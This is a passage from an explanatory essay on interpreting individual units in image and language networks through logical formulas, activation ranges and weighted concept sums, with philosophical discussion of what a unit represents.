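The language study is therefore stronger than the image study in one respect. Its search had no information about which words were shortcuts, yet it found units that match shortcuts other researchers had already documented in the data. But the vocabulary consisted almost entirely of words, parts of speech and overlap, so the search could not have found anything subtler.

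A high IoU also doesn't guarantee that a formula is informative. Unit 473 has the highest IoU in the table, yet Mu and Andreas list it as "unclear". In this network a unit counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero, so some units fire on a large share of the pairs. If a unit fires on half of them, a formula that is true of every pair scores 0.5, even though it can't distinguish the pairs that make the unit fire from those that don't. "The premise contains a noun" is true of nearly every pair, and it was the most common single label in the layer, with 17 units.

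Unit 39 has the opposite problem, because its printed formula depends on the word "nobody". Gururangan and colleagues found that word in about 0.1% of the contradictory hypotheses in SNLI's training data. At that rate, it would appear in only a handful of the 10,000 probing pairs. If the printed formula is right, the score of 0.465 is based on very few examples, and the unit fires on far fewer than the 500 pairs that Mu and Andreas set as the minimum for their analysis.

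### Why better-explained units went with opposite results

Mu and Andreas next asked whether the network is more accurate when units that formulas describe well are firing. For each unit, they measured the network's accuracy on the inputs where the unit fires, then correlated this accuracy with IoU across units. The correlation was positive in the image network (r = 0.31), so that network tended to be more accurate when a well-explained unit was firing. It was negative in the language network (r = −0.60).

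They argue that what it means for a unit to be "well explained" depends on the vocabulary used in the formula. Beds and sinks are good evidence that a photograph shows a bedroom or a bathroom, so a unit that closely matches such concepts probably responds to something relevant to the scene. Single words are poor evidence about whether one sentence follows from another, so a unit that a short formula about words captures almost completely is probably not responding to what the sentences mean. The strength of the correlations fits this account. In the image network, the positive correlation grew as formulas got longer and described the units better. In the language network, the negative correlation was strongest when the formulas were short and therefore crude.

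The account seems right that a high score means a unit matches the concepts the researcher supplied, and that whether this is good depends on the concepts. But it does not fully explain the figure of −0.60. Mu and Andreas measured accuracy on pairs from SNLI, where the shortcuts mostly give the right answer. According to *HypoNLI* (2020), 99.7% of the hypotheses with "Nobody" are labelled "contradiction". Gururangan and colleagues found that three strong networks got 92 to 93% right on pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier could solve, but only 69 to 73% on the rest. A unit that fires for a reliable shortcut word should therefore go with *higher* accuracy on SNLI, and the shortcut would lower accuracy on other data.

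Differences in how often units fire may partly explain the negative correlation between IoU and accuracy. A unit that fires on many pairs can get a high IoU from an uninformative formula, and the network's accuracy on those pairs will be close to its overall accuracy, since they make up much of the dataset. A unit that fires on fewer pairs usually has a lower IoU, and those pairs may be especially easy. This pattern alone could produce a negative correlation. The examples fit this explanation. Units with recognizable word rules, such as 870 and 99, have IoUs around 0.12, while several of the units above 0.35 have formulas that amount to "the premise contains a noun" with a few exceptions. The analysis did not correct for firing frequency. The problem is much smaller in the image network, because the threshold makes every unit fire at the same share of locations.

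The positive correlation is not very stable either. Makinwa and colleagues remeasured it for three-concept formulas in the same image network, using different sets of images. It was 0.27 over images where the unit fired or the formula applied, and 0.12 over images where both did.

### Changing the input to change the answer

The evidence so far is about when units fire. Mu and Andreas also tested whether formulas can help someone control a network. In both networks, they studied the last layer before the answer, where the weight between a unit and a class indicates how strongly the unit counts for or against that class. They picked units with a large weight and a suspicious formula, then edited an input by hand to make the formula true or false.

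One unit that counts heavily toward "swimming hole" has the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". If the formula is right, turning the water blue should weaken the unit and make "swimming hole" less likely. Another unit counts toward "clean room" but also fires for ice and igloos, so pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor should push the answer toward "clean room". Mu and Andreas also showed the edited pictures to three other networks trained on the same scenes. Before the edits, all four networks named the original scene. Afterwards they gave these answers:

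| Scene and edit | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming hole, water turned blue | grotto | grotto | grotto | hot spring |
| Corridor, igloo added | clean room | alcove | igloo | corridor |
| Street, cradle added | fire escape | street | cradle | fire escape |
| Forest path, washing machines added | viaduct | viaduct | viaduct | laundromat |

All four edits worked on the ResNet-18, the network whose units they were based on. In one, adding washing machines to a forest scene made the network classify it as a viaduct. Few people would guess this result, but one of the units that count toward "viaduct" has the formula "washer OR laundromat OR viaduct".

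For the language network, the edits change the correct answer, and the test is whether the network's answer changes to match. Given the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" and the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking", the network correctly answers "entailment". Changing the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" makes "neutral" the correct answer, because the premise leaves open whether anyone else is cooking. The network answers "contradiction", as the formula for unit 39 predicts. In another pair, where women sit around a table doing crafts, adding "near a couch" to the hypothesis has the same effect, as predicted from a unit that fires for couch-related words. In two further examples, the network's answer stays the same after the edit. These are weaker evidence, since an edit might leave a network's answer unchanged for many reasons.

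The edits show that a person can use a formula to find a mistake that the network makes. This is useful, and it is a fairly demanding test of the formula, which has to be right about an input that the search never scored. The edits also show that turning the water blue caused the answer to change, since nothing else in the picture was different.

The edits do not show that the change in answer went through the unit in question. Blue water alters the activations of many units at once, and any of them could be responsible. AlexNet has no unit 483, but it also switched from "swimming hole" to "grotto". Mu and Andreas reasonably concluded that the networks had learned a shared bias in the training photographs. But if the bias is that widespread, the ResNet-18 may have several routes from blue water to "grotto". A more direct test would be to edit the picture while holding that unit at its original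 activation and see whether the answer still changes. Mu and Andreas did not do this, and they warned readers not to treat the formulas as "causal proof that a model is encoding a concept".

Mu and Andreas reported only a handful of successful edits, and one conference reviewer found "tantalizing examples, but no large-scale measurements" in this part of the paper. Another reviewer asked how much the results depend on the size and position of the pasted objects, so Mu and Andreas varied both. The igloo worked quite reliably unless it was too small, and the cradle worked less well. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, described such edits as simple proofs of concept that depend on human trial and error. They automated the search for images to paste, using the activations of a whole layer and no formulas for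 single units. For all but one of 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes in an object classifier, they found a natural image that produced the intended mistake on at least one photograph. Successful edits are evidently common, so one success is only modest evidence that the formula behind it is correct. A fair test would compare edits designed from formulas with edits designed without them, and count the failures of both.

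### Limits of the method

Mu and Andreas acknowledged that they studied only the last layer before the answer in each network, so they could not see how a formula's parts come together in earlier layers. This omission is important for the idea that units apply rules, because the most direct evidence of a rule would be weights through which earlier "water" units excite unit 483 and earlier "blue" units inhibit it. Olah and colleagues had traced the curve detectors' inputs in this way. A search over single units also cannot find a concept that a network spreads over several units. Mu and Andreas also left open whether a formula could replace its unit as a working part of the network.

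Their vocabulary was also fixed, so the search can only approximate a concept that the dataset doesn't label, and AND, OR and NOT cannot express that one thing is above another. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, have since removed the need for hand-labeled images. The user writes a list of concepts, and a separate model marks where each one appears. On 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on the same kind of scenes, formulas for the strongest activations reached a mean IoU of 0.079 with these automatic labels and 0.070 with human ones. The vocabulary can now be as large as the user wants, but the user still has to think of the right concept and list it.

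The formulas leave most of the units' behavior unexplained. Even at length 10, a unit and its formula overlap on only about a tenth of the area that either covers. Mu and Andreas suggested that the remainder could be noise in the activations, errors in the units' responses, or concepts missing from the dataset. In the language network, scores were still rising at 30 concepts, by which point a formula is too long to read easily.

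## What a formula leaves out: weaker activations, graded responses and better formulas

Because of the 0.5% threshold, Mu and Andreas's formulas for image units don't describe weaker activations, although these are often well above zero and still feed into later layers.

The threshold also affects which concepts appear in the formula. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) repeated the search on 100 units while lowering the threshold in steps, from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%. As the threshold fell, colors became more common in the formulas and objects less common. Label size alone doesn't explain this shift. A lower threshold produces a larger mask, which suits labels that cover large areas, but color and object labels cover similar areas on average.

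Weaker activations would be safe to ignore if they had no effect on the network's answers. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on the image classifier ResNet-50 by ablating one unit at a time. For each of 50,000 photographs, they measured how much the ablation changed the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of how wrong an answer is. They ranked the photographs by the unit's average activation on each one.

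| Photographs with the highest activations | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| top 2% | 10% |
| top 10% | 31% |
| top 50% | 77% |

A photograph in the top 0.2% matters more than seven times as much as an average one, but such photographs are too rare to account for much of the total. However, the total adds up the sizes of all changes, regardless of direction, so thousands of changes too small to affect any answer can make up a large share of it.

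### A formula for each range of activation

La Rosa and colleagues' method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, gives each unit several formulas instead of one:

1. Collect the unit's nonzero activations across the probing dataset and sort them into five groups of similar values, using a standard clustering algorithm.
2. For each group, make a mask with a 1 wherever the activation lies between the group's smallest and largest values.
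3. For each mask, search for the three-concept formula with the highest IoU.

They chose five groups because using more mostly produced the same formulas. The table gives their results for the ResNet-18 that Mu and Andreas studied. The last column is the share of the network's answers that changed when they masked the activations in that range.

| Range | Mean IoU | Unspecialized | Answers changed |
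|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The lowest range has the best scores and the least informative formulas. These formulas are often lists of colors, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across units. Networks with random, untrained weights got such formulas in every range. La Rosa and colleagues therefore treat them as the search's default results for random activations, and call a range "unspecialized" if its formula is one of them. They interpret an unspecialized range as one where the unit recognizes nothing specific or ignores what is there.

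A high IoU is compatible with this. If a formula covers half of all locations and the unit's mask covers a random third of all locations, the two overlap at one sixth of the locations and together cover two thirds. The IoU is then 0.25, close to the average for the lowest range.

Activation ranges seem to be unspecialized when they are close to zero. La Rosa and colleagues studied a DenseNet-161 layer without ReLU, where activations can be negative. The middle range was unspecialized for 95% of units, while the lowest and highest ranges were each unspecialized for only 5%. Strongly negative activations can apparently be as specific as strongly positive ones.

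Masking each range of activations affected the answers, which supports studying weaker activations as well as the strongest. But masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of answers, almost as many as masking the entire highest range, which includes them. Mu and Andreas's formulas therefore describe an influential part of a unit's behavior, but far from all of it.

Among the specialized ranges in ReLU layers, weaker activations tended to correspond to general concepts, such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones to more specific objects. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets across its whole range, but in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Weaker activations also tended to surround the object that the stronger ones marked. This last pattern may be partly an artifact, because enlarging a late layer's coarse map by interpolation puts a ring of intermediate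 values around every peak.

La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemantic across their full activation range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found at the highest activations. Unit 368, for instance, responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The remaining units had related concepts in every range.

The rise from 31% to 85% could have happened even if weaker activations were no more mixed than strong ones, because a unit now has to pass five tests instead of one. If each range independently had a 31% chance of an incoherent formula, 84% of units would fail at least one test. Real ranges are not independent, though, and La Rosa and colleagues call their own judgments subjective.

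### Ranges in language models

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, report a related pattern in language models. Their units are single numbers in the hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. They ran the models on texts sorted by category, such as news articles about sports, business, world affairs or technology, and recorded each unit's activations for each category. A unit's activations for one category roughly form a bell curve. In the units that respond most strongly, the curves for different categories tend to have different centers.

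Unit 1525 in Llama-3.2-3B is one such unit. Technology articles near the middle of their bell curve are about microchips. Those at the upper end are closer to business news and mention subscription plans and a stock exchange, and those at the lower end include one about gene-altered "marathon racers".

To test whether these ranges matter, Haider and colleagues defined a category's range as its average activation plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations, which covers about 99% of its texts. They then set units to zero either only when their activation fell within that range or for every text. In a GPT-2 model that sorted encyclopedia articles into 14 categories, both methods left the model barely able to recognize the target category, lowering accuracy by 78 and 81 percentage points. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 1.5 points when units were set to zero only within the range, and by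 15 points when they were always set to zero.

The ranges overlap more than this result suggests. For Llama on news articles, the overlap was below 25% in only 18% of the comparisons between two categories, and above 75% in 28% of them. For texts sorted by emotion, the figures were 4% and 42%. The ranges were most separate in BERT, an older language model that Haider and colleagues had trained further on these categories. That training would itself tend to push the categories apart in a late layer.

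Masking by range also has a built-in advantage over masking whole units. It removes nearly the same activations on texts from the target category, and the same number or fewer on other texts. It should therefore usually do less damage to other categories, unless the ranges are identical. But the ranges are wide. If two bell curves have the same spread and their centers are two standard deviations apart, the curves overlap by only about a third, but the range for one category contains 69% of the other's activations. This may help explain why masking by range in Llama still lowered scores on the other news categories by 48 points, compared with 66 for masking whole units.

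Different activation ranges can also reflect degrees of a single concept. For example, a unit that tracks how technical a text is might have low activations for sports, higher ones for business and the highest for software. Oikarinen and Weng found an image unit, number 140, that responds to different kinds of birds at different levels, and "bird" describes most of its behavior. Another, number 136, responds strongly to snow and skiing and weakly to dogs, a pattern that is harder to place on a single scale.

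### A weighted sum in place of a formula

Oikarinen and Weng's alternative is to describe a unit by a weighted sum of concepts:

activation ≈ w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

P is the probability that a concept is present in the image. They take it either from human labels or from a model that scores how well a phrase fits a picture. Their method uses at most ten concepts and adds one only if it clearly improves the prediction. In the last block of ResNet-50, it used between four and five concepts on average.

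A simplified version of unit 136 shows the difference from a formula. Suppose its activation is 3 × snow + 1 × dog, where each concept is either present (1) or absent (0).

| Picture | Activation | Above 0.5? | Above 2? | Above 3.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | no | no | no |
| dog only | 1 | yes | no | no |
| snow only | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| dog and snow | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| **Best formula** | | dog OR snow | snow | dog AND snow |

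The weighted sum gives the right activation for all four pictures. Each of the three formulas has a perfect IoU at its own threshold, but they suggest different rules. Either concept is enough under the first formula, while the last requires both. The unit is the same in each case, so the choice between OR and AND depends only on the threshold.

A separate formula for each range doesn't solve this problem. The range around 1 contains only pictures with a dog and no snow, so its formula is "dog AND NOT snow". A reader would probably conclude that snow inhibits the unit, but snow excites it more than anything else does. Snow is missing from this range only because it pushes the activation higher.

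A logical formula can also describe a unit better than a weighted sum does. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 when a picture contains both a dog and snow, and 0 otherwise. The formula "dog AND snow" then describes the unit exactly. If the four kinds of picture are equally common, the best weighted sum (with a constant added) predicts 0.75 for pictures with both concepts, 0.25 for pictures with one and −0.25 for pictures with neither, so every prediction is off by 0.25. A weighted sum is therefore a better description only if the concepts' effects on the activation add up.

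Oikarinen and Weng tested their descriptions by predicting activations on new photographs. For ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.38, compared with 0.12 for Network Dissection's labels and 0.19 for the best rival method. The rival methods all give a unit a single description, and the comparison did not include Mu and Andreas's formulas. The test supports using several weighted concepts instead of one label, but it doesn't show that summing weighted concepts works better than joining concepts with AND and OR. Oikarinen and Weng argue for that separately, on the grounds that formulas discard information by treating a unit as either on or off.

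The predictions are also still poor. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a unit's activation. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the network's real activations with the predicted ones, the descriptions scored 0.07, where 0 is no better than always using the unit's average and 1 is perfect. They suspect that much of the difficulty comes from units that have no short explanation.

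Some units in a vision transformer, an image network built like a language model, were exceptions, with correlations above 0.9. For one of these networks, the method used fewer than two concepts per unit on average, although it could have used ten, partly because it stops early when it finds nothing that helps. But it described at least one unit, number 1541, accurately with a single concept, as the feature-detector view would predict.

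*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* goes further and proposes describing regions of activation space instead of units. A ReLU unit is either off or passes on its weighted sum. Each pattern of on and off units therefore marks out a region, called a polytope, in which the network computes one fixed weighted sum of its inputs. On this account, what a unit's activation means can depend on which other units are on, so neither a label nor a formula for that unit alone would be enough. But even ten units allow up to 1,024 patterns, so researchers have to group regions before they can describe them.

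### Finding the best possible formula

Even with a fixed threshold, Mu and Andreas's beam search can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* reports how often this happens. At 0.005 seconds per formula, checking every formula of up to three Broden concepts would take more than two years for a single unit.

The solution is to calculate the highest score a formula could reach before comparing it with the unit location by location. Suppose a unit fires at 100 locations. Concept A covers 30 of these and 50 others, and concept B covers 20 of these and 10 others. In the best case, A and B never overlap where the unit fires, so "A OR B" covers 50 of those locations. All of B's other locations also lie inside A's, so the formula covers only 50 locations where the unit doesn't fire. Its IoU cannot exceed 50/(100 + 50), or 0.33. If another formula is already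 known to reach at least 0.35, the search can discard this one.

The algorithm calculates a similar limit for all the formulas that could be built from a partial formula, so it can discard whole families of formulas at once. It examines the most promising families first and stops when no remaining formula could beat the best it has found. The limits are tightest where each location has only one label, because the counts can then simply be added or removed. In the hardest tests on ResNet-18, the algorithm calculated an exact IoU for only 47 formulas per unit on average. It took about 1.6 hours per unit, roughly as long as the original search.

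On a dataset with overlapping labels, the original search returned a non-optimal formula for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. Some of these formulas had the same score as the optimal one and differed only in how they joined the concepts. Where the two searches returned different formulas, the optimal search raised the average score only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18 and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. Incomplete search is therefore not the main reason formulas fit units poorly.

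The better search supports the case for rules in one way: the formulas that the original search missed often contain AND or AND NOT. For unit 56 in ResNet-18, the original search found "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with an IoU of 0.045. The best formula is "(table OR chair) AND dining room", with an IoU of 0.051, which is more coherent and more like a rule. The original search probably missed it because "table OR chair" is a poor match until the last step removes the tables and chairs in other rooms.

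Formulas with nearly equal scores can suggest quite different rules. The best formula for unit 45, "(house AND NOT garage) OR roof", scores 0.1633. The formula from the original search excluded manufactured homes instead of garages and scored 0.1632. A difference of 0.0001 is far too small to show which of the two exclusions the unit applies, if it applies either. For unit 21 in AlexNet, the original formula described roads in street scenes, while the best one describes floors in waiting rooms and home poolrooms. Both score about 0.03, below the cutoff that Bau and colleagues used for calling a unit a detector.

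A formula can include an exclusion that no image tests. The original search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains no ball pit in a dining room. The optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same score but applies the exclusion only to flowers, for which the dataset has images that test it.

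The evidence therefore supports the rule reading better for some parts of a formula than for others. Houses and roofs appear in both formulas for unit 45, so the evidence that they excite the unit is fairly good. The evidence for the exclusions is much weaker, although without them the description would look like a list rather than a rule.

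## Whether a rule differs from a detector

The rule "water, but not blue" and the single feature "muddy water" might fit exactly the same pictures. It isn't obvious, then, that the two descriptions of a unit disagree about anything. Mu and Andreas explained the difference between a detector and a rule only through examples, but their results suggest an argument with three premises:

1. For many units in late layers, the best short description in human concepts is a compound, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".
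2. No single feature covers the same cases.
3. The compound predicts how the unit responds to new inputs and how it affects the network's output.

If all three premises are true, "applies a rule" seems to describe these units better than "detects a feature", but there is a serious objection to each.

### Every unit has a formula

The first premise depends on the word "short". Without it, the premise would be true of every unit, provided the concepts can distinguish the inputs that make the unit fire from the rest. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (Dehghani, 2026) gives the standard method for writing a unit's formula, which is to list every combination of concepts for which the unit fires, describe each combination with AND and NOT, and join the descriptions with OR. For example, a unit that fires for exactly one of A and B gets the formula "(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)".

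The recipe works equally well for a unit that fires at random, but the formula can be enormous. Twenty concepts have about a million possible combinations, so the formula for a unit that fired on a random half of them would have about half a million parts. A formula is therefore evidence of a rule only if it is much shorter than a list of the cases. Mu and Andreas's formulas are short, but most are lists joined by OR, and they fit the units loosely.

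Conversely, any detector can be rewritten as a rule over simpler parts. A curve detector combines edges at successive angles, and a dog-head detector combines eyes, a snout and fur. If applying a rule only means combining simpler things, nearly every unit applies one, and the claim about late units is no longer interesting.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a similar problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. Whether a property is simple or compound depends on the words a person starts with, so "grue" can't be rejected just for being an artificial compound. Someone who grew up with "grue"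 and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise) would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

The same is true of unit 483, whose formula would be a single concept in a language with one word for blue water and another for all other water. In that language, "water" would be a compound of the two.

Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have a record of using successfully in predictions. That is reasonable for people, but a network need not share their vocabulary. The nearest equivalent would be to prefer properties that the network uses repeatedly. If earlier units respond to water in general and many later units take input from them, then water is a basic property for that network.

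### A feature without a label

Unit 102 in Mu and Andreas's image network has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", with an IoU of 0.12. Mu and Andreas concluded that it detects vertical rails, which all three objects share and for which the dataset had no label. From the formula alone, the unit looks like a good example of a rule, because no common word covers all three objects.

This interpretation is plausible, but Mu and Andreas did not test it directly. One reason to doubt it is that the dataset has a label for railings, which appears in the formula for unit 106, but the search did not include that label in the three-concept formula for unit 102. Many of the labeled railings may have horizontal bars or be too small in the picture. Or the unit may respond to something narrower than vertical rails, such as evenly spaced bars of a certain thickness.

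Mu and Andreas based one of their pasting experiments on this formula, though they print it there under a different unit number. The cradle they pasted fits the formula and also has vertical rails, so it does not help to decide between the two descriptions. A picture that fits only one description would be more informative, such as a cradle with solid sides, which fits the formula but has no rails, or a picket fence, which has rails but fits no part of the formula.

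Other units resemble Unit 102. For 78 of the 88 units that Mu and Andreas judged meaningful, a person could see one thing that the items in the formula had in common. Those formulas may reflect gaps in the dataset's labels more than rules in the network.

The other 10 meaningful units are better candidates for rules because their formulas contain an exclusion. The 40 polysemantic units best fit the claim that no single feature covers the same cases, since nobody found a common feature in lists such as "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". But calling such a list a decision rule would be odd when nothing seems to connect its parts.

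Defenders of rules can reply that this objection proves too much, because one can always suppose that a unit detects some unnamed feature, just as one can always write a formula for it. The cat-and-car unit might respond to a V-shape. To be more than speculation, the proposed feature has to yield predictions of its own. For example, if the unit detects "vertical rails", it should fire on a picket fence.

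### When firing is a mistake

Suppose unit 102 fires on a bus. It may have correctly detected vertical rails, or correctly applied a rule that includes buses. Or it may be a fire-escape detector that fired in error. Its activation is the same in all three cases.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor raised about thoughts in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains it with a mental state that dogs usually cause, but that a fox can also cause in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or fox", and a person who takes a fox for a dog has made no mistake. A theory of representation has to explain why the state means only "dog". Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the same problem arises for neural networks. An activation correlates with many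 things, so correlation alone cannot determine which it represents.

A search that maximizes IoU can run into this problem. Suppose a unit fires at 80 of 100 dog locations, at 10 of 50 fox locations and nowhere else. "Dog" scores 80/110, or 0.73, and "dog OR fox" scores 90/150, or 0.60, so the search returns "dog" and counts the foxes as errors. Now suppose the unit fires at only 20 of the dog locations and the same 10 fox locations. "Dog" scores 20/110, or 0.18, and "dog OR fox" scores 30/150, or 0.20. The search now adds foxes to the formula, but only because the unit misses more dogs. Most units in the image network have scores this low or lower, so some of the extra concepts in their formulas may be mistakes.

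A common response is to ask what the state is for. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) imagine a brain area that responds equally to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. If we consider only the information it carries, the area represents "face or outlet". But if its task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is an error. An artificial network's training task can play the same role. Landau and Keren draw here on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who argues that a state can acquire a function through learning as well as evolution.

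But a function can be ambiguous too, as philosophers have found in a long dispute about the frog's fly-catching cells. The frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and what it catches is usually food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes several answers to the question of what the frog's visual state represents:

- Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the state. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught something nutritious, so the state represents frog food.
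- Karen Neander looks at what the visual system can respond to. It cannot sense nutrition, so evolution cannot have favored it for responding to nutrition, and the state represents something small, dark and moving.
- Nicholas Agar combines the two, so that the state represents small, dark, moving food.

Fodor objected that appealing to evolution cannot settle which of these answers is right. If flies and small, dark, moving things always go together in the frog's habitat, snapping at one is exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that evolution favors a trait for the effects that contribute to success. Hearts thump whenever they pump blood, but they spread because of the pumping. This reply works for hearts but not for the frog, because the fly's appearance and its nutritional value both contributed to the frog's success.

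Fred Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and he saw a similar difficulty in some ocean bacteria. Tiny magnets inside them point to magnetic north, which leads the bacteria down to mud with little oxygen. The magnets' function could be to indicate north or to indicate low oxygen. In 1986, Dretske suggested that a creature definitely represents a distant thing only if it can learn new ways to detect it. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus is that none of these proposals is convincing.

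The dispute is unresolved, but it helps separate what unit 102 is sensitive to from what made its firing useful during training. On Neander's approach, the unit represents the property it is sensitive to, which may be vertical rails. It is then right to fire at a cradle, and any mistake happens later. On Millikan's approach, the unit represents whatever made its firing useful. If that was fire escapes, it is wrong to fire at a cradle. Neither approach obviously implies that the unit represents "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". However, a unit in this layer has a weight to every scene class, so it may have several uses, and Millikan's approach might then give several answers.

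### What one unit can compute

It also matters whether a single unit could carry out the rule in its formula. The idea that neurons perform logic goes back to McCulloch and Pitts's *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). The paper showed that propositional logic (AND, OR and NOT) can describe the behavior of any network of simplified all-or-none neurons, with some additions for networks that contain loops. Dehghani explains that a neuron in their model fires if enough of its excitatory inputs are active and none of its inhibitory inputs is.

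A modern unit uses weights instead. Take two inputs, A and B, each either present (1) or absent (0). The unit fires when the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant called the bias, is above zero. Weights of 1 and 1 with a bias of −0.5 give OR. Changing the bias to −1.5 gives AND. Weights of 1 and −1 with a bias of −0.5 give "A AND NOT B".

| A | B | OR | AND | A AND NOT B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
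| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | **0.5** | −0.5 | **0.5** |
| 0 | 1 | **0.5** | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | **1.5** | **0.5** | −0.5 |

The sums in bold mark the cases where the unit fires. In each column, these are exactly the cases where the rule is true.

No choice of weights lets one unit compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of A and B is present. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the bias b. The unit would have to meet four conditions:

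- Neither present: b ≤ 0
- Only A present: w₁ + b > 0
- Only B present: w₂ + b > 0
- Both present: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the conditions for "only A" and "only B" gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the conditions for "neither" and "both" gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These cannot both be true, so no single unit can meet all four conditions. Two layers are enough. One unit computes "A OR B", another computes "A AND B", and a later unit fires when the first is active and the second is not.

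A single unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible rules on two inputs, and exclusive-or is one of the two exceptions. With four inputs, one unit can compute only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible rules.

Even so, one unit could compute any formula that Mu and Andreas's search can return for the image network, if its inputs were the concepts in the formula, because the search adds one concept at a time. Suppose a weighted sum is positive exactly when the formula so far is true, and always stays between −M and M. Giving a new concept C a weight of M adds "OR C", since C by itself then makes the sum positive. A weight of −M adds "AND NOT C", and a weight of M with the bias lowered by M adds "AND C". For "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", this method gives weights of 1, 1 and −2, with a bias of −0.5.

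So the search can never return an exclusive-or, even for a unit that behaves like one. A single unit can compute the formulas it does return, which fits the rule view. But this isn't evidence that units work this way, because the search can't return any other kind of formula.

A complex rule credited to one unit is partly computed by the layers before it. Unit 483 could apply its formula in one step only if earlier units responded separately to water, rivers and blue. Recognizing water in a photograph is much harder than excluding blue, so those earlier layers would have done most of the computation. If an earlier unit already responded to water that isn't blue, unit 483 might only pass its signal on. If a late unit did behave like an exclusive-or of A and B, earlier layers must have done some of the combining.

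NOT is also weaker in a modern unit than in a logical formula. In McCulloch and Pitts's model, one active inhibitory input prevents firing, however strong the excitation. In a modern unit, a negative weight only subtracts from the sum. If A has an activation of 2 instead of 1 and B is present, the sum for "A AND NOT B" is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the unit fires anyway.

### Three meanings of "program"

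Mu and Andreas refer to "the programs implied by our explanations". "Program" can mean a formula for when a unit fires, the steps that make it fire, or what its firing contributes to a decision. Their search provides only the formula.

The same formula can describe units that work through different steps. Each of these two small networks computes exclusive-or:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
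| Hidden unit X | A OR B | A AND NOT B |
| Hidden unit Y | A AND B | B AND NOT A |
| Output unit | X AND NOT Y | X OR Y |
| Output fires for | exactly one of A and B | exactly one of A and B |
| Output after ablating Y | fires for A, B or both | fires for A without B |

A test that only records when the output unit fires cannot distinguish the networks, but ablating Y can. Dehghani points out more generally that many different networks can realize the same logical proposition.

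The formula also does not specify how the unit affects the network's answer. In the language network, Mu and Andreas's formulas for units 133 and 941 both include "inside" and "indoors" in the hypothesis, along with other words. Unit 133 has weights of 0.088 toward contradiction and −0.125 toward entailment, while unit 941 has weights of −0.023 toward contradiction and 0.086 toward entailment. If the formulas are right, the word "indoors" in the hypothesis makes both units fire, and they push the answer in opposite directions. Mu and Andreas could predict the effects of their edits because they used these weights as well as the formulas.

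A description can predict when a unit fires without describing how the unit works, which weakens the inference from accurate prediction to the claim that the unit applies a rule. Similarly, a driver who copies the car in front may stop at every red light without applying the rule about red lights.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Naming features may leave out the steps as well. Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made this case in a personal essay. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, is mainly concerned with directions in activation space, of which a single unit is the simplest example. Smith separates three claims that researchers often run together:

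- Networks represent some or many features as directions.
- Networks represent all, or nearly all, of their features as directions.
- Each of these directions has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation.

Smith thinks there is good evidence that networks represent many features as directions, but doubts the other two claims. If all three were true, a long enough catalog of features would completely describe a network. Smith is unsure how many researchers believe this outright, but thinks some of their plans rely on it, such as checking every feature in a network to see whether it is safe.

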